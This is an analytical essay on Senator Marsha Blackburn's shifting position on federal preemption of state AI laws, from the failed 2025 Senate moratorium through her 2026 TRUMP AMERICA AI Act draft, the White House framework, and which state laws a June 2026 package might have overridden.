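*US Senator Blackburn opposes latest proposal to pause state AI laws* (Whitford, 2025) reported that Blackburn withdrew her support on the evening of 30 June 2025. In her statement, she thanked Cruz for his efforts but called the wording "not acceptable to those who need these protections the most". She warned that it could let large technology companies "continue to exploit kids, creators, and conservatives".

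In her next sentence, she set a condition for accepting preemption later. She said states had to remain free to protect their citizens "until Congress passes federally preemptive legislation" such as KOSA and a privacy law. By Monday night, she objected to restraining the states before Congress passed those laws, an order she had been willing to accept on Sunday.

This fits her record better than a general defence of states' rights would, since her 2017 privacy bill would have overridden state laws. In *On AI, Congress Just Provided a Huge Win for Children, Creators, and Conservatives*, a 7 July 2025 article, she wrote that states could try different approaches and that Congress could then, "if necessary", choose the best of them as national standards. She also added the NO FAKES Act to the list of laws Congress had to pass first.

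Blackburn's condition was vague in two ways. Calling KOSA "federally preemptive" was odd, because the Senate version sets a minimum standard and so displaces relatively little state law. She also did not specify which state laws Congress could block once it had passed these bills. She might have meant only laws on the same subjects, which would allow a narrow trade, or state AI laws in general, which would allow a very broad one.

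### Why she changed her mind in a day

Tennessee's interests explain what Blackburn asked for better than they explain why she backed out. Her likeness exemption matched Tennessee's ELVIS Act, and Jonathan Skrmetti, the state's attorney general, joined her at the June briefing and praised her again after the vote. But the state's musicians and children needed the same protection when she accepted the compromise on Sunday as when she rejected it on Monday.

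The flaw in the text is also not enough to explain why Blackburn abandoned the compromise when she did. She sponsored the amendment, and it contained the burden condition from the start. Her office may have missed what the condition could do, or noticed and thought the risk acceptable.

The reaction to the compromise changed between Sunday and Monday. Arnold and Bullock published their analysis at 9:55 p.m. on Sunday, about 24 hours before news of Blackburn's withdrawal, and it specifically addressed the laws she was trying to protect. On Monday Common Sense Media (2025), a children's advocacy group, opposed the new text and complained that the senators had written it without the group's input. Cantwell's staff collected similar objections in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Markey File Amendment to Strip AI Moratorium from GOP Reconciliation Bill*. They came from Songwriters of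 North America, a coalition of more than 130 organisations, and two prominent Trump allies, Steve Bannon and Mike Davis, who said the exemptions had a loophole the size of a semi-truck.

The critics were largely children's advocates, musicians and conservatives, the people Blackburn claimed to be protecting. She was apparently referring to them when she said the wording was unacceptable to "those who need these protections". Axios (2025) reported that the pushback focused on the burden condition.

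Cruz blamed outside pressure more directly, telling the Senate that the deal "would have passed easily" but that "outside interests opposed that deal", according to Privacy Daily's *State Lawmakers Renew Bipartisan AI Effort After Moratorium Fails in Senate*. He had a reason to blame outsiders for the failure of his own proposal, but the dates support him. Blackburn was also resisting pressure to support the deal. Cruz said that Trump had called it "a terrific agreement", as Andrews reported in *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law moratorium as compromise falls through*.

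His claim that the deal would have passed easily is more doubtful. Republicans held 53 seats, so with the vice president's tie-breaking vote they could lose three senators. Hawley, Paul and Ron Johnson of Wisconsin had been among the strongest opponents of the moratorium before the compromise, and Susan Collins of Maine joined the opposition on Monday. If all four had voted no along with every Democrat, Cruz would have lost even with Blackburn's support. The compromise might have won some of them over, but Blackburn could reasonably have feared being blamed for a bad deal that failed anyway.

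The most plausible account combines these explanations. Blackburn wanted to protect laws such as Tennessee's, her allies told her the compromise would not do so, and the text gave them good reason to think that. This is an inference, since StateScoop noted that she offered nothing beyond her public statement when Politico asked why the deal had collapsed. It is also unclear whether better wording would have satisfied her. When Axios asked whether she was negotiating further changes, her spokesperson replied that she now supported removing the provision. Her position may have hardened, or she may only have run out of time, since the Senate had already begun voting on amendments.

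### The vote of 1 July

After the deal collapsed, Blackburn approached Cantwell about a joint amendment, according to Cantwell's office. Cantwell and Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, had already filed one to remove the moratorium. Blackburn and Cantwell's proposed text was a single instruction, "Strike section 40012," which removed the $500 million fund along with the condition attached to it.

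The Senate voted to strike the moratorium at around 4:30 in the morning on 1 July, according to EPIC's *Senate Overwhelmingly Votes to Strike AI State Law Moratorium* (2025). Before the vote, Cruz put forward the compromise on Blackburn's behalf, although she no longer supported it, and then withdrew it. The Congressional Record's *Daily Digest* (2025) lists both steps. The Senate therefore never voted on the five-year version. It removed the ten-year one by 99 votes to 1, with Thom Tillis of North Carolina opposed.

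Cruz himself was one of the 99. Axios (2025) reported that he had suggested approving the amendment by voice vote, which would not have recorded individual positions, but that Blackburn asked for a recorded vote. By then the moratorium had almost no chance of surviving. A Republican who still favoured it had little to gain by voting to keep it, and would have gone on record against an amendment that its sponsors presented as protecting children.

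About 53 senators had opposed the moratorium before it collapsed, a much smaller majority than the one that voted to remove it. According to news reports, all or most of the 47 Democrats were expected to vote against the moratorium. Blackburn, Collins, Hawley, Johnson and Paul had come out against it, and Lisa Murkowski of Alaska co-sponsored the amendment to remove it, according to the Congressional Record (2025). Some of the other 46 Republicans who voted for removal surely had doubts about the moratorium, but others were committed supporters of it.

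Mike Rounds of South Dakota was one of them. He told Privacy Daily that the final text was "simply not workable" and that he would rather see two Senate committees negotiate a long-term solution with the AI and intellectual property industries. He voted with Blackburn because he disliked this version, so his vote is weak evidence of how he would vote on another.

Even firm opponents of the moratorium did not necessarily oppose preemption itself. Senators could object to the ten-year term, the threat to broadband money, the use of a budget bill and, above all, the absence of any federal rules. Blackburn had just named her conditions for accepting preemption. Cantwell said after the vote that removing the moratorium would let senators work together on a national framework for AI, though she did not say whether that framework should override state laws.

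The vote showed that a moratorium without federal protections could not get through the Senate in July 2025, even when it needed only a simple majority. It did not test a bill that combined preemption with federal rules. Eric Null of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group that had opposed the moratorium, told StateScoop that some preemption might have had a role if Congress had written a good federal standard first. He also advised the states to keep watching Washington, because "I suspect we will see this language again". Before the end of the year, Republicans were trying to attach a new version to the annual defence bill.

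## How did Blackburn come to write a preemption bill of her own?

On 19 December 2025, less than six months after the 99–1 vote, Blackburn published the outline of a federal AI law that would override some state laws. House Republicans had just failed in a second attempt to block state AI laws without replacing them. President Trump had responded with an executive order calling for a national standard, and Blackburn said he had asked her to draft one. The draft she released in March 2026 combined preemption with the federal protections she had demanded in 2025. It also contradicted White House policy on copyright and on lawsuits against AI companies.

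### The defence bill attempt

In November 2025 Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, said Republican leaders were seeking support for a ban on enforcing state AI laws, StateScoop reported. They wanted to add it to the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), an annual defence bill to which Congress often attaches unrelated measures. Trump backed the idea. On 18 November he complained on social media of "overregulation by the States" and called for a single federal standard, according to JURIST's *Attorneys general warn against blocking state AI regulation* (2025).

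The proposal would have overridden most state AI laws without adding any federal rules, according to Axios' *What Trump could do next on state AI laws*. The moratorium the Senate had rejected in July also lacked federal rules, and the new proposal met similar opposition from state officials and Republican members of Congress. On 2 December Scalise conceded that the defence bill "wasn't the best place" for it, according to Bloomberg Law's *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress* (2025).

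Fox News named Blackburn, Josh Hawley and Ron Johnson as three Republican senators who welcomed the failure, but they disagreed about what should come next. Johnson doubted that Congress could write a good AI law and thought it should pass "a lot fewer laws" in general. Hawley wanted a federal standard that started with a ban on chatbots for minors. Blackburn's spokesperson said she would continue her "decade-long effort" to pass federal standards for the virtual space. In the statement Fox quoted, the spokesperson did not defend the states' right to regulate AI, which is consistent with Blackburn objecting only to preemption that offered nothing in return.

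### What Trump ordered in December

Trump signed an executive order on 11 December, published as the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). A president cannot repeal state laws by decree, so he told federal agencies to put pressure on the states in other ways:

- The attorney general had 30 days to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.
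- The commerce secretary had 90 days to identify "onerous" state AI laws and to make the states that had them ineligible for part of the remaining federal broadband money.
- Other agencies had to consider refusing discretionary grants to states unless they agreed not to pass or enforce such laws.
- The head of the FCC had to open a proceeding on a federal disclosure standard for AI models, which would override conflicting state rules.
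- The head of the FTC had to explain when the federal ban on deceptive practices overrides state laws that make AI models alter truthful answers.

The broadband money came from the programme that Ted Cruz had tried to use against state AI laws in June 2025. Trump's condition applied only to money meant for purposes other than building networks, so states had less to lose than under Cruz's first version.

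Trump also told David Sacks, his adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, and Michael Kratsios, his science adviser, to write a legislative recommendation for Congress. The law they recommended had to override state AI laws that conflicted with the administration's policy of a "minimally burdensome" national standard. They could not propose overriding otherwise lawful state AI laws on child safety, data centre infrastructure or a state's own use of AI.

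The child safety exemption limited only what the advisers could propose to Congress. It did not stop the attorney general from suing over a state's child safety law, or the commerce secretary from calling that law onerous.

The order reversed the sequence Blackburn had set as a condition in June 2025, that federal protections come first. Until Congress set a national standard, the administration would act against state laws it considered excessive. Blackburn still praised Trump, saying in *Blackburn Unveils National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a release from her office, that he had "rightfully called on Congress" to pass federal standards "instead of pushing AI amnesty", her term for a moratorium. She did not mention the lawsuits or the broadband money.

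### From the outline to the draft

After she defeated the moratorium and before the order, Blackburn discussed a national framework with Trump, who recommended that she work with Sacks, according to The Washington Times (2026). The newspaper called it "no coincidence" that the order used her "four Cs": children, creators, conservatives and communities. The order's list is only roughly the same, with copyrights and censorship in place of creators and conservatives.

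Influence may have run in both directions. In early December, before the order, Blackburn's spokesperson had given Fox a list with "consumers" where "communities" later appeared. Her promise of "one federal rulebook" also came after Trump demanded "only One Rulebook" in a post, which the blog Spiegelstuff (2025) quoted from a newsletter by The Hill. Sacks spoke of five Cs, adding competitiveness and listing censorship instead of conservatives, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Trump Administration AI Policy Framework Calls on Congress to Enact Legislation* (2026).

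Blackburn called her proposal the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act, an acronym whose full form includes "Eliminating Regulatory Interstate Chaos". In January she promoted it as a "first stab" and a "starting point". In her 27 January article *Why America Needs One Rulebook for AI* (Blackburn, 2026), she wrote that it "would preempt state protections with strong federal guardrails".

The bill changed considerably between the outline and the March draft. The December version would have required developers of the most advanced models to plan for catastrophic risks and report to the Department of Homeland Security, according to *TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Section-by-Section*, a summary from Sen. Marsha Blackburn's office. It would also have overridden state laws on how those developers manage such risks. Her office's March summary, of the same title, lists neither those requirements nor the override. It also no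 longer mentions a fund for veterans' housing or a rule giving American businesses first claim on advanced chips.

Other parts became tougher on technology companies. Blackburn had first proposed reforming Section 230, the 1996 law that protects websites from most lawsuits over what their users post, but in March she proposed ending it.

### The March draft and the four Cs

Blackburn released the text on 18 March 2026 as a discussion draft, open to comment but not formally introduced as a bill. It had 291 pages in 17 titles, according to Latham & Watkins' *Trump Administration Takes Major Steps Toward Comprehensive Federal AI Regulation* (2026).

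Roll Call's *AI draft bill would revamp online landscape* showed that Blackburn had assembled much of her draft from colleagues' bills. Besides KOSA, it included proposals from two Republicans, Hawley and Lindsey Graham, and four Democrats, Chris Coons, Peter Welch, Dick Durbin and Maria Cantwell. Including these bills gave several senators a reason to support the draft, but each addition also gave some company or interest group a reason to oppose it.

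**Children.** The draft would require chatbot developers to take reasonable care to prevent foreseeable harm to users, including adults. The FTC would set minimum safeguards and treat violations as unfair or deceptive practices. The draft also included KOSA and Hawley's GUARD Act. The GUARD Act would require age checks, ban AI companions for minors, and set fines of up to $100,000 per offence for chatbots that solicit minors for sexually explicit conduct or encourage suicide.

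Durbin's AI LEAD Act would let federal and state attorneys general and private individuals sue AI developers over defective products, for harms ranging from property damage and death to psychological anguish. Customers could not sign these rights away in a contract, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026).

Suppose a homework chatbot encourages a distressed 15-year-old to hurt himself, and its developer knew from testing that it sometimes did this. Under the draft, the FTC could act against the developer for failing to take reasonable care, prosecutors might seek a fine, and the boy's parents could sue over the chatbot's design. KOSA by itself would give parents no such right against a social media company, so in this respect the draft was stricter on AI developers.

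Two years after becoming law, the draft would also end Section 230, social media companies' main protection against lawsuits over users' posts. That weakened the sponsors' case that KOSA would not lead to censorship, because companies facing lawsuits over the posts themselves would have a strong reason to delete anything risky.

**Creators.** The draft included the NO FAKES Act and would also declare that unauthorised copying for AI training is not fair use. Fair use is the rule in US copyright law that allows some copying of protected works without permission, and AI developers rely on it as a defence when they train models on books and songs. Under the draft, a songwriter whose work a company had copied for training could sue without having to overcome that defence.

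The draft would go further for models trained on another model's output, a method called distillation. It would presume that such a model contained copyrighted material unless the developer proved otherwise by clear and convincing evidence, a demanding standard. Copyright owners could also obtain subpoenas to find out whether a developer had used their work.

**Conservatives.** Providers of high-risk AI systems would need annual independent audits for discrimination based on viewpoint or political affiliation. Federal agencies could buy only language models that were truthful and politically neutral, a rule Trump had already imposed by executive order.

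In her January article, Blackburn wrote that AI models had invented criminal allegations against conservatives, including her. The audits would only partly address this complaint. They could show whether a model invented more allegations against Republicans than against Democrats, but a model that defamed both equally might pass.

**Communities.** Large data centres would have to pay for the power infrastructure they needed instead of passing the cost to households. Certain companies would have to report every quarter on jobs lost to AI. Blackburn also listed under this heading a federal programme to test advanced AI for dangers such as loss of human control. Developers would have to take part before deploying their systems and, according to Barnes & Thornburg, would be fined at least $1 million a day for refusing.

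The draft contained much more regulation than its title suggested. The law firm Jones Walker had already noted this gap in the December outline, pointing out that Trump had promised a "minimally burdensome" standard while Blackburn's bill imposed a duty of care and several kinds of liability. *Trump just released a framework to govern AI* (2026), in the libertarian magazine Reason, called the draft's liability rules punitive and argued they would greatly slow AI development.

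### How the White House framework differed

Two days after Blackburn released her draft, the White House published its *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which contains the recommendations Trump had ordered. These are short policy statements without legislative text, so some of the comparisons are between a detailed rule in her draft and a single sentence in the framework.

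| Subject | Blackburn's draft | White House framework | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children's safety | Duties of care; no AI companions for minors | Parental controls; features that reduce sexual exploitation and self-harm | Same aim, weaker duties |
| Age checks | Verification for all chatbot users | "Commercially reasonable" checks, such as a parent's word | Partial conflict |
| Lawsuits | Government and private suits against AI developers | No "open-ended liability" | Conflict |
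| Digital replicas | NO FAKES Act | Consider a federal law with exceptions for parody, satire and news | Broad agreement |
| AI training | Unauthorised copying is not fair use | Courts should decide | Conflict |
| Section 230 | Ends after two years | No recommendation | Unclear |
| Political bias | Audits of private systems; neutral models for agencies | No federal pressure on companies to alter content for partisan reasons | Partial conflict |
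| Advanced AI | Compulsory federal evaluation before deployment | More government expertise, in consultation with developers | Conflict |
| Data centres | Operators pay for power infrastructure | No higher bills for households; faster permits | Broad agreement |
| State AI laws | Limited override, which varies by title | Override of laws that impose "undue burdens" | Conflict over scope |

The two sides were furthest apart on copyright. The White House held that training on copyrighted works was legal and recommended that Congress not influence how courts settled the question. Blackburn's draft would have settled it in favour of copyright owners. Latham & Watkins expected the White House to resist her on this point.

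It is harder to judge how far apart Blackburn and the White House were on children's safety. Mitchell reported that Blackburn made chatbot developers responsible for safety while the White House made parents responsible. This is partly true, but the White House also wanted Congress to require companies to provide safety features. It objected to "ambiguous standards about permissible content". Whether KOSA is such a standard depends on whether one accepts that it regulates design rather than speech. Vice President JD Vance had endorsed KOSA in February, according to Mitchell (2026) in *Blackburn Releases Framework for AI Rulebook*, so some of the administration presumably accepted it.

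The White House had also narrowed its protection for state child safety laws. The December order barred White House advisers from proposing to override any otherwise lawful state AI law on child safety. In March they proposed to spare only "generally applicable laws protecting children". A state law requiring hourly chatbot reminders for children, which would have been safe under the December wording, might not have been safe under the March wording because it applies only to chatbots.

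Another passage in the framework exempts general laws "including particular laws to protect children", which a court could read more generously. Still, the White House framework reused "generally applicable", one of the phrases that had caused trouble in the compromise Blackburn abandoned in June 2025.

Blackburn played down these differences. In *America Needs One Rulebook for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published by her office, she claimed that her bill would accomplish the "six key objectives" of the White House framework. She had listed them a few days earlier in *Blackburn Announces Growing Momentum for TRUMP AMERICA AI Act* (2026): protecting children, safeguarding communities, supporting creators, preventing censorship, enabling innovation and preparing workers for AI. These match the framework's first six headings but leave out the seventh, the preemption of state laws.

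Another reason the two proposals differed is that Blackburn had written hers for people who wanted protection from AI companies, while the White House wanted a bill that would make those companies' work easier. Her list of supporters included the main trade groups for recorded music and film, the Authors Guild, parents who had lost children to online harms, and several groups worried about the dangers of advanced AI, but no major AI developer.

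When her office described the package in June, it did not mention the copyright rule, the end of Section 230, the lawsuits against AI developers or the bias audits. She may have dropped them to reach an agreement, since the remaining provisions were close to what the two sides already agreed on.

### Did Trump ask her to write it?

Blackburn said repeatedly that Trump had asked her to write the bill. On the day she released the draft, she told a Senate Commerce Committee hearing that he had asked her "to take a shot at drafting this". She described the draft as a guideline for where to start the discussion, Roll Call reported. In April she told Mitchell that she had spoken directly with the president while preparing the bill and had also worked with people in the White House.

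The White House did not confirm this. When the Daily Signal asked in March whether it supported her draft, a spokesperson replied that it was having "productive conversations with legislators". Roll Call received the same sentence by email and noted that it did not directly address her proposal. Axios's *Blackburn rolls out updated AI plan in bid to lead Trump's agenda* (2026) cites an unnamed source who said she had been working with the White House on the draft. That supports her claim of cooperation, but not her claim that Trump had requested the bill.

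Her account is plausible. Nobody at the White House contradicted it in these reports, and Trump could easily have denied the conversation she described. But he could have asked her to attempt a first draft without approving anything she wrote. Two days later, his administration published recommendations that conflicted with her draft on copyright and liability. Nathan Leamer, an advocate of AI innovation, mocked her bill as the "name, image, and likeness" version of the White House framework, apparently meaning that it used Trump's name without following his policy.

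### Reversal or consistency?

Blackburn's statements about state laws are the strongest evidence that she reversed herself. In 2025 she defended them as protections for children and musicians. From December she also called them a "patchwork" that had "hindered AI innovation", which was the technology companies' main complaint. In her January article, she took credit for saving state laws such as Tennessee's ELVIS Act, and a few sentences later promised a bill that would "preempt state protections".

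Her response to the executive order also fits this reading. She praised it, even though Trump was threatening states with lawsuits and the loss of federal money before Congress had passed any of the protections she had insisted on. In 2025 she had fought an attempt to use broadband money in much the same way. If she believed that states should be free to act until Congress did, she had good reason to object. She may have avoided criticising Trump to keep his help with KOSA, but her response would still be inconsistent with that principle.

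Other evidence also suggests that Blackburn's position was consistent. She told The Washington Times that she had supported federal preemption since 2012, when she and Welch, then both in the House, proposed a privacy law with one set of rules and one regulator. Her privacy bills of 2017 and 2019 took the same approach. In the same interview, she said it was a "really bad idea" to stop states from enforcing their laws while they waited for Congress. She had taken essentially the same position on 30 June 2025, and her response to the defence bill attempt was compatible with it.

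The draft also met most of her 2025 condition. It contained KOSA and the NO FAKES Act, and it put the federal protections and the preemption in the same law, so states would not have to give up their rules in exchange for a promise of federal ones. Mike Davis and Steve Bannon, who had attacked the 2025 compromise for its loopholes, both endorsed the December outline, so they evidently did not think she had changed sides.

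The condition had loosened a little, however. In 2025 Blackburn had also named a consumer privacy law among the things Congress should pass before overriding the states, but her March summary included only data protections for minors and no general privacy law. She had not always put protections first, either. For about a day in June 2025, she had accepted a five-year moratorium with no federal law in return.

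Blackburn had for years favoured letting Congress override the states, so on balance she did not reverse her position. She did change how she described state laws, and she tolerated pressure on the states from Trump that she had resisted from Cruz. In the spring it was still unclear how much state authority she would give up, since her draft would have displaced relatively few state laws. Her March release, *Blackburn Releases Discussion Draft of National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), did not use the word "preemption". By June her office was calling the proposal under negotiation an "AI preemption package", as quoted in Axios' *White House, Hill relaunch effort to block state AI laws* (2026).

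## Which state laws would the package have displaced?

Nobody appears to have published the text of the June package. On 17 June, Loesel (2026) wrote in *A Pyrrhic Bargain on AI Preemption*, a commentary for the James Madison Institute, that the public still did not know how broad its preemption would be. Any answer for June is therefore an inference from the bills the package was supposed to contain, as they stood that month, and from what Blackburn's office and unnamed sources said about the rest. In August the U.S. Senate Commerce Committee posted a substitute version of KOSA by Blackburn, which may have changed that bill's clause on state law.

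On that evidence, Tennessee's ELVIS Act would almost certainly have survived. California's law on frontier AI models and Colorado's AI law probably would have too, because none of the bills Blackburn's office listed covers their subjects. It is unclear whether state laws on companion chatbots for children would have survived.

### What KOSA and the NO FAKES Act would override

The Senate version of KOSA would override state provisions only where they directly conflict with it, and would let states give minors stronger protection, according to a summary of the bill. If KOSA led a video app to stop sending alerts to 15-year-olds at midnight, and a state required it to stop at nine, the company could obey both by stopping at nine, so the state rule would stand. KOSA would therefore displace few of the laws that states have passed to protect children.

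Even a floor can lead to lawsuits, because people disagree about what protects a child. A state might require platforms to let parents read a 16-year-old's private messages. Its legislature would call that stronger protection, but a platform could argue that the requirement puts some teenagers in more danger at home and so does not qualify.

The NO FAKES Act leaves the states less room. The text that the U.S. Congress printed on 24 June would preempt "any cause of action under State law" that protects a person's voice or likeness against digital replicas in an expressive work, such as a song or film. A cause of action is a legal ground for suing. The bill spares:

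- claims over digital replicas that already existed under state statutes or common law on 2 January 2025
- claims under state statutes specifically about sexually explicit or election-related replicas, whenever the state passes them
- claims that existed on 2 January 2025 against people who distribute products or services capable of making replicas

The bill sets something close to a floor for older state laws, since a state can keep a claim that is stricter than the federal one, but it sets a ceiling for newer laws. The Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn summarised the effect as preempting "future state laws regulating digital replicas", but the cutoff was January 2025, well before the bill came up for a vote. The sponsors chose that date for the version they introduced in Congress in 2025 and kept it when they revised the bill in May 2026. Laws that states passed in the intervening 16 months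 would therefore be subject to the ceiling.

According to the legal blog Byte Back (2026), eight states have passed laws specifically on AI replicas: Tennessee, California, Illinois, New York, Utah, Arkansas, Montana and Washington. Any of these laws that came after the cut-off could lose its claims over fake songs and films.

Byte Back regards a New York law of December 2025 as a close question. The law requires advertisers to disclose their use of a "synthetic performer", meaning a computer-generated performer who is not recognisable as any real one. It would probably survive, despite its date, because the federal clause displaces claims that protect an individual's voice and likeness, and the New York law covers only performers who resemble no real individual.

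Neither KOSA nor the NO FAKES Act would affect state laws on catastrophic risk or on the use of AI in hiring. If Blackburn had joined the two bills and kept their own preemption clauses, the White House would have gained a limit on new digital replica claims and very little else. That seems too little for what her office called an "AI preemption package", so the negotiators were probably working on an additional clause. The White House presentation that Mitchell's sources described also suggests this, since two of its five points were on preemption.

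### How the other proposals compare

Three other 2026 proposals show what an additional clause might have looked like. Blackburn wrote one, the House passed another, and the third was the rival draft by Representatives Obernolte and Trahan.

| Proposal | What it would override | Floor or ceiling | Duration | Main exemptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senate KOSA (2025 text) | State provisions that directly conflict with it | Floor | No end date | Stronger protections for minors |
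| NO FAKES Act (June 2026 text) | "Any cause of action" over digital replicas in expressive works | Ceiling for new laws | No end date | Claims existing on 2 January 2025; sexually explicit and election-related replicas |
| TRUMP AMERICA AI Act (March 2026 draft) | Varies by title | Floor for child safety; probably a ceiling for new replica claims | No end date reported | Some state consumer protection powers |
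| House KIDS Act (June 2026 text) | Less protective state laws that conflict with it | Floor | No end date reported | More protective state laws |
| Obernolte-Trahan draft (June 2026) | Laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models | Ceiling | Three years | General laws; use and deployment of AI; powers the draft grants to states |

Blackburn's March draft of the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act copied the NO FAKES Act almost word for word, according to Manatt's *Major Federal AI Developments Signal a Rapidly Shifting Regulatory Landscape* (2026), so it presumably included the same January 2025 cut-off for digital replicas. Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states* reported that the draft would override "at least some" state AI laws but preserve some of the states' consumer protection powers.

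The December outline went further and would also have overridden state laws on catastrophic risks from frontier developers. According to an analysis in the National Law Review, the outline would "largely" have preempted state laws on digital replicas but spared generally applicable law, including common law and sector-specific rules.

House Republicans tried something close to subject-matter preemption in the KIDS Act but had to give it up. The version a House committee approved in March would have preempted state laws "covering similar ground", according to Tech Policy Press' *Bipartisan Smorgasbord of Children's Online Safety Legislation Passes the House*. Democrats on the committee objected that it would remove too many state laws without an adequate federal standard to replace them. On 22 June the committee's leaders announced a compromise that turned the preemption into a floor, according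 to Roll Call's *Bipartisan changes expected to kids' internet safety bill* (2026). The Congressional Research Service's *The House Passes the KIDS Act* also calls the result a "federal floor".

The compromise text, U.S. Congress' *Kids Internet and Digital Safety Act* (2026), has a separate section on state law in its title on obscenity, so it might treat a state's age checks for pornography sites differently from the state's rules for social media.

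Critics still worried that the revised bill would make it harder to sue social media companies over how they design their products. If it did, this would probably be because a company that had followed the federal rules could argue in its defence that a jury's verdict against the same design conflicts with those rules.

**The Obernolte-Trahan draft.** The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act was not part of Blackburn's package, but it was the only published text that June to set out broad preemption of state AI laws in detail. eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance* (2026) places the preemption in Section 121, which would bar states for three years from passing, keeping or enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026) explains that states could still regulate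 what happens after a model's release, including how companies distribute, offer and use AI products.

The draft defines development as what a developer does to a model before deploying it, including setting its training goals, training or fine-tuning it, and testing whether it is safe enough to release. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reported that the draft's transparency and auditing requirements for large developers would also expire after three years. States would regain their powers when the federal rules lapsed.

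### How broad is a "subject"?

Audrey Cook, Blackburn's spokesperson, had described a ban on states "legislating on the same subject matter" as the package. The ban's reach would depend on how closely a state law must relate to the federal subject to be preempted, and how broadly the statute defines that subject.

Congress has several standard phrases for the connection, and they vary widely in reach. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock 2026) compares some of them in its analysis of the Obernolte-Trahan draft. Bullock also co-wrote the critique of the 2025 compromise between Blackburn and Cruz. Suppose a state law forbids companies to sell a chatbot to schools unless it refuses sexual conversations with pupils, and companies can make it refuse reliably only by retraining the model.

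- If Congress preempts laws "relating to" AI development, the state law falls, because it has a connection with how companies train models.
- If Congress preempts laws "specifically regulating" AI development, the state law probably falls. It is about sales on paper, but in practice it tells companies how to train.
- If Congress preempts only laws that "expressly regulate" AI development, the state law probably survives, because its text regulates sales and never mentions training.
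- If Congress preempts only laws that conflict with its own, the state law survives unless a company cannot obey both or the state law frustrates the federal one.

Bullock's reading of "specifically regulating" is a prediction based on how courts have treated comparable wording, since no existing preemption statute uses the phrase. In *National Meat Association v. Harris*, the Supreme Court considered a California ban on selling certain pig meat. Federal law barred states from regulating how slaughterhouses operate, but California argued that it was regulating sales. The court held that the ban worked as a command to slaughterhouses, and that states could otherwise escape preemption by rewriting any slaughterhouse rule as a ban on sales.

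Cook's formula is closest to a "relates to" standard. *The Inconsistent State of U.S. Tech Policy* (2026), a paper from the Family Online Safety Institute, warned that such a standard could displace any state legislation that touches on the same subject, whereas a conflict standard removes only laws that clash with federal rules. The paper was written months before the June talks, about several children's safety and privacy bills then before Congress.

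Because the required connection is so loose, the formula's reach depends almost entirely on how a bill's subject is defined. If KOSA's subject is platform design, the formula would reach state laws on addictive feeds. If it is children's safety online, the formula would also reach chatbot laws for children, state age checks and parental consent rules. A company might even argue that the subject of the NO FAKES Act is generative AI, though Cook's assurance that the preemption was not blanket suggests that nobody intended that reading.

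Cook's word "legislating" is also ambiguous. A ban on legislating might stop states from passing new laws but not from enforcing existing ones. The Obernolte-Trahan draft explicitly covers both, applying to laws a state establishes or continues in effect. But a spokesperson's statement to reporters may not be worded as precisely as a statute, so the verb is weak evidence of what the package would have covered.

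Blackburn lost support on both sides because the preemption was vague. Child safety advocates feared that it would be too broad. Loesel, who wanted relief from state AI rules, thought it was too narrow to be worthwhile. He argued that the administration would be giving up Americans' freedom of speech online for a "narrow, still undefined" override, and advised it to walk away.

### Tennessee's ELVIS Act

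The ELVIS Act would remain in force under the NO FAKES Act because Tennessee enacted it in March 2024, nine months before the cut-off. The exemption for existing claims over digital replicas covers the right to sue that it grants against people who publish fakes, and a separate exemption for products and services covers the right to sue people who distribute voice-cloning software. Donaldson concludes that the federal bill would not preempt the act, while Byte Back says only that it would "likely" qualify. The bill's text supports Donaldson's reading. The state's older protection for ordinary photographs in advertisements does not cover digital replicas, so the federal clause would not affect it.

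The bill would protect Tennessee's existing act but take away most of the state's power to strengthen it. Suppose that in 2028 the legislature let singers sue any music site that failed to remove a fake song within 24 hours. The federal law would probably displace that provision, because a song is an expressive work and the claim would not have existed on 2 January 2025. Tennessee would then have only its 2024 protections unless Congress acted.

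A broad subject-matter clause elsewhere in the package could in principle have overridden these exemptions. Blackburn would probably have rejected such a clause, since she had abandoned the 2025 compromise after critics warned that it would not protect this same law.

### Companion chatbot laws for minors

Most of the published clauses would leave in place a state law requiring chatbots to remind children every hour that they are talking to a machine. KOSA does not clearly cover one-to-one chatbots, and if it did, it would still allow stricter state laws. The NO FAKES Act would affect the state law only if that law gave people a legal claim over chatbots that imitate them. The KIDS Act has a section on chatbots but preserves more protective state laws. Blackburn's March draft also set a minimum standard for child safety that states could exceed.

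The Obernolte-Trahan draft is harder to apply. The Future of Privacy Forum expects laws about how companies offer chatbots to the public to be easier to preserve than laws that require changes to how a model is trained, tested or designed before release. A requirement to show an hourly reminder should survive, because an app can display the message without any change to the model. A rule that a chatbot must never encourage a child to self-harm is more vulnerable to preemption, because a court might treat it as regulating development if companies can meet it only through training. Bullock considers it uncertain whether Idaho's Conversational AI Safety Act would survive, because it addresses the companies that operate chatbots, but some of them may have to change the underlying model to comply.

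Under the June package, the same state law could have been preempted or left in force, depending on how broadly the drafters defined KOSA's subject. But if Mitchell's unnamed sources were right that the White House proposed to preempt state versions of the GUARD Act by name, that definition would not matter for those laws.

### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, applies to developers of frontier models, which it defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. The largest developers must publish a plan for handling catastrophic risks. Developers must also release information about the risks of each new model and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger.

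None of the components Blackburn's office named in June deals with catastrophic risk, so SB 53 would very probably have survived. If the package had overridden state laws only on the subjects of those components, developers of the most advanced models would have remained subject to the same state safety laws as before.

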